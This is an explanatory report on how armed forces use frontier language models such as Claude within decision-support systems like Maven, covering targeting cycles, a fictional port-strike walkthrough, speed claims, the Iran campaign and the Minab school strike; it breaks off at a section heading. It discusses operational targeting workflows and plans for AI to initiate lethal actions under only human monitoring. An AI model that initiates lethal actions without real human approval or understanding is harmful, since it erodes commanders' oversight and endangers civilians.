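# How military operators use frontier AI models in time-pressured decisions

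## What do military operators ask of a frontier model, and how little time do they have?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and answers written requests with new text. Armed forces buy access to these models from vendors, the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A defence contractor often builds the model into military software. The operator is the service member or civilian who reads the output and acts on it or passes it to a commander.

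Much other military AI is computer vision. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tank" or "truck", usually with a confidence score. An LLM writes open-ended text, so the same model can condense forty reports, draft an order or answer a question that nobody foresaw. This makes it useful to a staff but hard to test. The two also fail differently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the classic classifier failure, in which software trained on European or winter scenes is used to find tanks in a desert. Classifiers can also assign high confidence to a wrong label. An LLM may invent facts (hallucination) or drift from its context, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to warn operators when an output is likely to be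 wrong mostly do not exist yet.

The distinction between the two is less clear now that some LLMs accept images as well as text. Dantas (2026) examined such models in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*. The Brazilian Air Force funded the work, and military analysts took part as volunteers.

### The system around the model

In military use, the model is normally one part of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and offers information, rankings or options to a person who makes the decision. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting, is the best-known American example. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a decision-support system as one that performs six functions.

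- **Ingest.** The system takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, logistics data and even chat messages, and links them in a knowledge base that it keeps current.
- **Generate.** It draws from that base what a particular job needs. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units able to intercept them; a logistics planner gets the units most likely to run short.
- **Enable.** Users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
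- **Automate.** Once a person has approved a decision, the software writes and sends the messages that carry it out, such as fire orders to an artillery unit.
- **Share.** Other authorised users receive all or part of the knowledge base, filtered by classification and need to know.
- **Interface.** The system exchanges data directly with older military software, so that nobody has to retype it.

An LLM is best suited to generating, and to the parts of automating and sharing that consist of writing. Databases, classifiers and ordinary code can do most of the rest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for giving LLMs narrow roles rather than having one large model do everything.

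### What operators ask for

Summarising intelligence seems to be the most common request. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* (March 2026), a source familiar with the military use of Anthropic's model Claude said its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and pick out what is relevant faster than an analyst could.

Operators also ask about the situation in front of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give examples, from their own experience, of questions that come up late in mission planning. If a ship reports that half its launch cells are out of action, which Tomahawk missiles can it still fire? If planners swap one weapon for another, are the crews qualified to use the replacement? A model can help with these questions only if it has access to the ship's report and the crews' qualifications.

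Other requests bear more directly on the decision. A fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, may want likely threats in order of priority, each with the unit best placed to engage it. A planner may want a course of action, one of several plans that a staff presents to a commander. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates tools that improve awareness of a situation from tools that propose courses of action, and puts Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project built around LLMs, in the second group. Proposed plans are harder to check than summaries. An officer can compare a summary with the reports behind it, but a proposed plan has no original to compare it with, and the officer can't see the options the tool left out.

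Logistics gets less attention, though it may suit these systems better. One of CSET's two case studies is about supplying ammunition to US Army artillery. Staff forecast demand, then collect each unit's report of what it has left and what it expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then write the order, largely by hand, and plan routes and transport. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to keep a draft order up to date and ready for a commander to send, while routing software produces a delivery plan in minutes. The full system does not exist. Its routing would use the kind of algorithm that parcel companies use, rather than a language model.

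LLMs are better suited to helping staff rewrite documents for allies, so that each partner nation receives only what the release rules permit. The CSET paper uses this as an example of a role narrow enough to minimize hallucination. Mistakes would still matter, because a model could reveal a secret by removing too little or leave an ally badly informed by removing too much.

### How a target becomes a strike

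The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it and assessing the result. US joint doctrine, in the edition by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), sets this inside a loop of six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives targeting guidance.
2. Staff develop possible targets and put them in order of priority.
3. They analyse which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect.
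4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the result, which feeds the next round.

The phases can overlap, and the loop has no fixed length. The pace depends on how the target entered the loop. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, which staff know about, have vetted and have prepared action against. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which were either known but not selected for the current cycle or not expected at all. For these, units run a compressed sequence within phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

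Some targets fall partly into both categories. A commander may know that a mobile missile launcher exists, plan in advance how to attack it and still have to wait for it to appear. When such a target is dangerous or valuable enough, the joint force commander can designate it time-sensitive and accept more risk to strike it.

The same general intelligence standards apply to deliberate and dynamic targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. So operators tend to have the least written information when they have the least time, which is also when a quick summary is most tempting and hardest to check.

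### From seconds to three days

As of a March 2026 CBS News report, the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was deploying AI tools, so the last column of this table is an inference from how the tools work.

| Time available | Decision | What does most of the work | Plausible job for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Whether to fire at an incoming missile or drone | Older automation tied to radar | None in the engagement; analysis and planning beforehand |
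| Minutes | Whether to strike a target that has just appeared | Sensors, classifiers, targeting software and staff | Collecting what the files already hold on the target |
| Hours | Which course of action to recommend | Staff, with planning tools on trial | Drafting and comparing options |
| 72 hours | Which aircraft strike which targets on a given day | Planners with spreadsheets, slides and older software | Writing instructions and versions for allies |

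Some defensive weapons have to respond within **seconds**. The US Navy's Phalanx gun detects fast incoming objects by radar and shoots at them without human permission (Defense One, 2025). Aegis on ships and Patriot on land can also engage automatically. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace this capability in both to 1980s expert systems, an early form of AI that follows explicit rules, which operators could switch on. An LLM has little to offer at this speed, because it generates its answer piece by piece and somebody then has to read it. CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in ballistic missile defence, but this could mean preparing plans or studying past attacks just as easily as taking part in an engagement.

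The older automation also has a mixed record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

Operators have minutes to act on a fleeting target, depending on how long it stays in one place and remains recognisable. A model could gather earlier reports on a building or vehicle while sensors track it, but its answer would be only as current as the files. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists and no-strike lists kept in several unsynchronised copies, so a site that one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list can remain a target on another's. A model reading the old copy would repeat the error.

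A high volume of targets can also turn a planned decision into a hurried one. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CBS News in March 2026 that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, so each has longer than that, but the time they can spend on a target then depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the target itself.

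Staff normally have hours to compare courses of action, and the US Air Force has published trial results for this task from a series of experiments called DASH. In the third, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Britain and Canada had an hour for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

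That comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the best tool against the people as a group and the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the company behind the best tool had also converted every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing pack into a form its software could read. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. Neither account makes clear how many of the tools were language models.

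The speed is believable, and it moves the bottleneck from writing options to checking them. A US general told a conference that in the preceding experiment a headquarters staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools generated ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He added that the AI's options were not necessarily fully viable. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that one algorithm in that round gave valid recommendations 70 percent of the time. With ten options from such a tool, a staff would expect about three bad ones, and finding them might take most of the 16 minutes.

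The slowest of these decisions is the joint air tasking cycle, CSET's second case study, which takes **72 hours** to produce the orders for one day of flying. The air component issues its directive 60 hours before execution and fixes the target list at 36 hours. It produces a master attack plan at about 24 hours and the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly, at 12. The cycle takes this long because planners must match every target with a suitable weapon and an aircraft that can carry it, and find that aircraft a crew, escorts, tankers and radio frequencies. If any of these is short, they have to rearrange the rest.

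Commanders dislike waiting to strike targets. In 2003, one of the CSET authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks get frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit targets that were already on file. Dynamic targeting is only a limited alternative, since few aircraft stand by for it.

Allocating aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think scheduling software could cut this to a few hours, most of them spent on review. They doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets and plan the tactics, and would leave this to experienced people. Software already generates the tasking order, which has a rigid, machine-readable format. Language models would be used for the "special instructions", which aircrew read as prose, and for the versions that go to allies.

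Their main obstacle is data. Suppose a target needs four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two free aircraft that can carry two missiles each. Unless the squadron's training records are in the system, the software cannot check whether those pilots are qualified on the missile, and somebody has to phone to find out.

### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" when an operator can monitor and halt the weapon, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. Officials now also use the phrase for decision support, where the machine doesn't fire anything and it is unclear how much of the decision the person really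 made. In decision support, the phrase can mean three things.

*Approving* means that nothing happens until a person consents. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, was referring to approval in this sense when he said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Approval is easy to record, but the person approving can still show automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.

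*Understanding* means knowing what the advice is based on well enough to see how it might be wrong. This takes time and access to the underlying reports.

*Being able to refuse in time* means having the means and enough time to stop an action before it takes effect. A Phalanx crew may be able to do this even if they don't approve each shot. A planner who signs a list of targets under a deadline may have no real chance to refuse, despite approving every target.

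US rules do not make clear which of these they require. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers functions in weapon systems, so it does not clearly apply to a model that only writes summaries. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon says a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, according to a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But US policy does not prohibit weapons that work without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The wording may change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. Senator Gallego (2026) responded with a letter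 of concern.

Three House members introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", a commander could comply through approval alone. For its first five years, the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, which comes closer to requiring that they understand what they approve. Missile defence would be exempt.

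*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts instead from the human reviewer's ability to refuse. It proposes a minimum of five seconds for human review of lethal decisions that are not time-critical, again with an exception for shooting down incoming projectiles. Five seconds is enough to press a stop button, but at an ordinary reading speed a person can read only about twenty words in that time, fewer than most models write before they reach a recommendation.

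## How does a model's output become a decision?

Software selects the data behind a model's answer before an operator reads it, and other software can then turn the operator's response into an order. Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of this whole process. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's own documents and the reporting of Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on all three.

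Project Maven worked before it had a frontier model. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video, and Palantir became its main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, benvanroo describes Claude as an addition to a working system. He worked around Project Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs Legion Intelligence, which builds AI systems for the Pentagon, so he knows the field and has a stake in it.

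A made-up request illustrates each step. A fires officer at a corps headquarters has to protect a port from mobile missile launchers and asks, "Which launcher sites should we strike first in the next 40 minutes, and with what?" Public sources describe the main steps that follow, but the port, the sites and the model's instructions are fictional.

### From 179 data feeds to a box on the screen

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources flowing into Maven in 2024, according to Manson, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data ranges from drone video and radar to intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to gather it from several disconnected systems, and even from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director,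 estimated that 97 percent of the time went into collecting data and 3 percent into analysing it.

The officer now sees one map, on which gaps in the data are harder to see. A stretch of road with no launcher on it may be empty, or the last satellite may have passed over it six hours ago. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an earlier CSET study of how the Army developed Maven, adds that the system restricts data by each user's role and clearance. Two officers who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different evidence.

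Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. How they mark it can matter as much as whether they find it. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, describes early trials in Somalia. The software judged each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and analysts quickly stopped using it. The team also had to choose between a box and a blob, because a blob could hide a weapon or anything else a person carried on the shoulder. The project improved its algorithms by using a lot of data and discarding most of them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

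An analyst then accepts or rejects each detection. This catches false alarms but not misses, because the software draws no box around a launcher it has overlooked. Analysts can't realistically check all the unmarked images themselves. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

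The operator's check can become a formality, even for false alarms. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little sense of why the machine had flagged each target.

In the port example, the software marks six sites. The analyst rejects one, a fuel truck, and accepts the other five, including Site B, which is a well-made decoy.

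### Where the language model comes in

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that describes three main tools:

- **Maven Threads** lets users ask questions about documents they upload.
- **Maven Agent Studio** provides interactive assistants with access to the organisation's own information and tools.
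- **Maven Logic** lets staff build and release functions that run on a language model, without writing code.

A separate feature helps staff decide what they may release to allies, using a library of disclosure policies that a language model can search.

According to benvanroo, these tools work on Palantir's "ontology", its linked database of things such as units, buildings and reports, and the model can use only the parts it has access to. Functions built with Logic can both read from and write to that database. A model's mistake can therefore be saved as a record, which the tools then retrieve as evidence when another user asks a question.

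Accounts differ on how close the models come to picking targets. Multiple sources familiar with US operations in Iran told CNN that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says of the same war that the language models are speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision, not finding targets through computer vision.

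Both accounts could be right. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces the Pentagon's imagery intelligence, told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. A model that does this could flag a site without analyzing any images, but it would also inherit any errors in the detections. For example, the record for site B lists a "launcher", and a model that reads only the record would have no basis for rejecting that label.

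Before a model receives a question, software of this kind usually adds standing instructions and searches the database for relevant records. Suppose the instructions in the port example are to favour recent detections and to name no more than three sites. The search finds 40 records on the five sites, and the software gives the model the ten that best match the question. The other 30, which the model does not receive, include an intelligence report that the enemy has been placing decoys around site B.

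The model recommends, in one clear paragraph, striking B first, then E, then C. The officer sees that paragraph but not the 30 unused records, the two sites removed from the list, or the rule that removed them. Every sentence in the answer agrees with a record the model received, so the model has not hallucinated anything, and checking the answer against its cited sources would turn up no mistake.

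The file on Site C describes it as an ammunition store, but nobody has verified that for nine years. On a dashboard, an old date or an empty field is easy to spot. benvanroo warns that a language model can produce a confident summary that never mentions such gaps. He raises this because outdated data probably explains the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though he does not know whether a model's summary played any part. A commentary in Defense One argues that the strike happened because the pace of targeting overwhelmed the ability to verify targets against the NGA's data.

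### A list goes in and a ranked list comes out

In a March 2026 news report, *A Defense Official Reveals How AI Chatbots Could Be Used for Targeting Decisions*, an unnamed US defence official described a use very close to the officer's request. Staff would give a chatbot a list of possible targets, the chatbot would rank them by priority, and people would check the result. As the "could" in the headline suggests, this is a possible use, and the report does not establish that any headquarters has ranked real targets this way.

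benvanroo thinks that Claude "almost certainly" did not prioritise targets inside Maven. Dedicated optimisation software already does this kind of work, and for a problem with fixed constraints it can find an answer that is provably the best. A language model only approximates one, although he sees some value in its flexibility when the constraints keep changing. He relies on public sources, however, so his view is an informed guess about a classified system.

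If staff do use a chatbot to rank targets, the safeguard in the official's account is a human check, but rankings are laborious to check. To confirm that 50 targets are in the right order, a reviewer has to compare each target's file with the next, which makes 49 comparisons. A reviewer short of time will probably read the top few and judge whether they look reasonable. That would catch a hospital ranked first, but not an urgent target ranked fortieth or left off the list.

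Reviewers also need to know what "priority" meant. The port officer wanted the sites most dangerous to the port. If the model was instructed to favour recent detections, it may have put B first because a drone had filmed it an hour earlier. Danger and recency often go together, so the list can look sensible even though it doesn't rank the sites by danger alone.

### From ranked options to an order

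Once a user selects a target, Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS's description does not suggest that a language model does this ranking, and benvanroo treats matching weapons to targets as a separate system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error. Each transfer also gave someone a chance to look at the target again. A single system removes the retyping errors but may also remove some of those chances to recheck the target.

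For site B, Maven lists two aircraft that can arrive in 12 minutes and a rocket battery that can fire in four. The officer picks the aircraft because their crews can look before they release a weapon. The comparison does not show that these aircraft are also the port's only protection against drones. Nobody entered that as a constraint, so it did not affect the ranking.

The commander receives a target, a proposed weapon and a short justification. The model read ten of the dozens of records behind them. The commander can ask for more information, but each question takes time, and the launchers may move within the 40 minutes. A commander who approves the strike at this point has legally made the decision, but on evidence that several layers of software and staff have already narrowed.

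Drawing on her reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision loop at which a human took part. Computers were replacing the human at three of these points, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. This roughly fits benvanroo's count, in which Maven could perform four of six targeting steps by 2024. Commanders still made the final decision to strike.

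The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but, as Lyngaas reports, sets no explicit limits on where in the process the military may use AI. AI's role may grow under targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. According to a Bloomberg account carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*), the revision says humans initiate actions in current systems and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would replace human approval with a chance to intervene, although the Pentagon repeated to Bloomberg its assurance about a human in the loop. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may already outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

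After approval, the user can order the strike from the same interface. Even a correct decision can be carried out wrongly at this step. Manson recalls a case from Afghanistan in 2001, when a targeting device ran out of power and, on restarting, reset its coordinates to its own position. The missile hit the American operators who had called for it. No AI was involved, but the cause was a default value that the users did not know about, and software with more layers has more places where users can miss one.

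Drones and other sensors then show the result, and Maven can store the damage assessment. At site B, the video shows a burning decoy, which the analyst mistakes for a launcher and records as destroyed. When the officer next asks about threats to the port, the model will count one launcher fewer, even though the real one is still there.

In principle, investigators could trace all of this. People told Manson that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data. For the port strike, the useful evidence would be the exact instructions, the ten records the model received and the 30 it did not. If the log kept only the question and the answer, investigators would get the misleading impression that the officer was careless and that the model had enough information.

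### What the speed claims count

The case for accepting these risks rests largely on speed. Most of the well-known figures go back to a few sources.

| Claim | Who makes it | What was counted | Accuracy reported alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, with data and access from the XVIII Airborne Corps | "Performance" in exercises, with no published measure | No |
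| Tenfold gain from computer vision, then fivefold from language models | An unnamed NGA official, in Manson's book | Targeting speed | No |
| 1,000 targets a day, rising to 5,000 | Manson's reporting, apparently from the same official | Targets "processed" or "hit", depending on the account | No |
| 30 targets an hour, rising to 80 | benvanroo, from public sources | Targets handled by one senior officer | No |
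| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, as a goal | Targets chosen or dismissed | Not yet a result |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. She reports that the corps matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which is widely seen as the most efficient in US history. Her study is about how the Army built the software, and she deliberately leaves out operational detail, so readers can't tell whether "matched" refers to targets per day, minutes per target or something else.

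The two cells differed in several ways besides AI. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while Scarlet Dragon was an exercise that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Satellites, networks and ordinary software also had about 20 years to improve. Contractors' engineers worked alongside the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon, and it is unclear whether the 20 include them. Claude cannot explain any of the gain, because the comparison predates its arrival on classified networks. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco restated the finding more strongly, writing that 20 people in 2022 "accomplished targeting work" that had required 2,000. They credit the analysis to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory but do not mention that the 20 were working in an exercise.

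The tenfold and fivefold gains and the rise to 5,000 targets a day are probably the same finding, since going from 1,000 to 5,000 is a fivefold increase and both versions lead back to the NGA and Manson's book. Accounts differ on what happened to the 5,000 targets. GZERO Media says the system processed them. *Point, click, destroy* says the United States could "identify and hit" that many. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising a WIRED excerpt from the book, says American forces actually hit them, up from fewer than 100 a day before computer vision.

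"Processed" is the most plausible reading. By Manson's count, US forces had struck about 6,000 targets in Iran after ten days, or roughly 600 a day, in the largest use of Maven so far. The figure of 5,000 does not match how the military has used the system, though it may describe what the system could handle.

An officer who handles 30 targets an hour has two minutes for each, and one who handles 80 has 45 seconds. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people who did nothing but review could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. An officer quoted by C4ISRNET in 2024 said that a "target pass" in the corps took less than a minute. Some of the time saved surely comes from not having to search for data, which is a real gain, but the published figures don't show how much comes from thinking less about each target.

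None of these claims comes with an error rate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gives no supporting measurements. The available accuracy figures cover only computer vision, and they are low. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites reports from 2024 that Maven's algorithms recognised tanks about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed such drops in accuracy and switched off the affected algorithms. For language models, benvanroo suggests an improvement of 5 to 8 percent in the accuracy of each decision, but he labels his numbers as illustrative.

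A fivefold gain in speed is hard to value without an error rate. If 2 percent of the targets that pass review are wrong, passing 1,000 targets a day produces 20 mistakes, and passing 5,000 produces 100. To keep the number at 20, the same staff would have to cut the error rate to 0.4 percent while spending a fifth of the time on each target.

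## What is known of their use in combat?

US commanders have confirmed that they used AI in the war against Iran that began in February 2026, but most claims about frontier models in that war come from unnamed sources. Analysts have filled the gaps with inferences from what the software can do. One news story can combine a figure that a general announced, a detail from an anonymous official and an analyst's inference, and later retellings often leave out where each came from.

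### Operation Epic Fury

US Central Command (CENTCOM) began Operation Epic Fury, the American part of a joint campaign with Israel, at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 28 February. Defense One, citing fact sheets and statements by US military units, reported that more than 1,000 targets were struck on the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April.

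Most of the first-day targets were probably on file long before the war, although commentators often treat that day as proof of what AI makes possible. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, calls the tempo unachievable by humans alone. But on 2 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the campaign as the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. AI may have helped staff to finish the target list, but they did not have to find 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

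The average over the following weeks, up to 6 April, was much lower, at about 340 targets a day. The supply of weapons, aircraft and targets may have limited the pace as much as review did. Faster processing could not have helped much by July. By then, Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

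Cooper's statement of 11 March is the main official confirmation that AI played a part. He said that advanced AI tools helped to sift large amounts of data and could turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans make the final decisions. He did not identify any system, as DefenseScoop pointed out. On 16 April he added that teams used AI "every single day" and that humans were always in the loop, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). His remarks are equally consistent with a language model that summarises reports, computer vision or a good search tool.

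### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude's use in the campaign has been reported but not officially confirmed. In March, sources told CBS News that the military was "likely" using AI programs, including Anthropic's, against Iran. According to benvanroo, Reuters reported that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude and that replacing it would take months. The government banned Anthropic's products hours before the bombing, after a dispute over contract terms, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, which is consistent with these reports. Claude was therefore very probably in use, but accounts differ widely on what it did.

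In the strongest accounts, the software came close to choosing targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates for them and ranked them by importance. It also relays the Guardian's account that the system recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

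All of these descriptions are about Maven as a whole, not its language model, a distinction that later coverage blurred. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one. In the earlier article, US forces struck 1,000 targets and the system suggested a number in the hundreds, and neither figure was for Claude alone.

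In Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, defence analyst Vincent Carchidi argues that Claude plays a much smaller role. He relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude harmonises Maven's other modules in some unspecified way but does not directly recommend targets. Like benvanroo, Carchidi treats Claude as an addition to a system that already worked, and infers that without it operators would have to do more steps by hand.

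Carchidi thinks the organisation around the software matters more than any one model. Targets traditionally pass from intelligence staff to weapons specialists, a lawyer, planners and the operations staff, and Maven compresses at least some of these stages. On this view, most of the gain in speed comes from removing delays as targets pass between people.

Maven's history doesn't show that staff kept Claude out of this work once they had it, and Carchidi calls parts of his description speculative. The official who told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster also implied that they played a bigger role than Carchidi allows. But a model can speed up targeting a great deal just by reading reports quickly. A CBS News source described Claude's use in terms close to this and added that the targeting process remained human-driven.

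The most likely account is that Claude summarised intelligence and passed information between tools. It may also have ranked targets, though the public evidence for that is weak. No published evidence shows that it approved any targets.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg's reporters in the Los Angeles Times. They interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, all of whom spoke anonymously.

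Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. Bloomberg describes the strike as the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children, which would probably be true even at the lowest count of children.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. The US target database still listed it as a military facility.

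| Date | Event | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A barrier separates the school from the base | Inferred by journalists from satellite data |
| 2017 to 2018 | A play area, painted walls and a football pitch appear | Visible in commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| February 2026 | Staff put the site into Maven, and it becomes a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
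| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit the school | Unnamed officials; the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon opens a full investigation | Official |
| September 2026 | A UN mission finds reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime | Official UN finding, not binding |
| 26 November 2026 | The Pentagon's findings are still unreleased | Press report |

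Outdated data is the best-supported explanation. Within two weeks of the strike, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. The Decoder relays reporting that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

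NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 show the walls and the playground, so images from 2019 should have shown them too. The age may be approximate, or the analysts may have had a picture of the school and not recognised it. If they did not recognise it, newer imagery might not have helped.

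The officials blamed haste as well as outdated data, which alone does not explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to settle on targets. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether anyone did target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, although a former senior intelligence official thought skipping it on the first day of a campaign was unthinkable.

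The school had stood in the same place for years, so the deadline came from the war plan rather than from any risk that the target would move. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. An extra day of checking would have done the attackers little harm, unless it had delayed the whole operation or given away the surprise.

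### Did Maven fail to warn, or did people ignore it?

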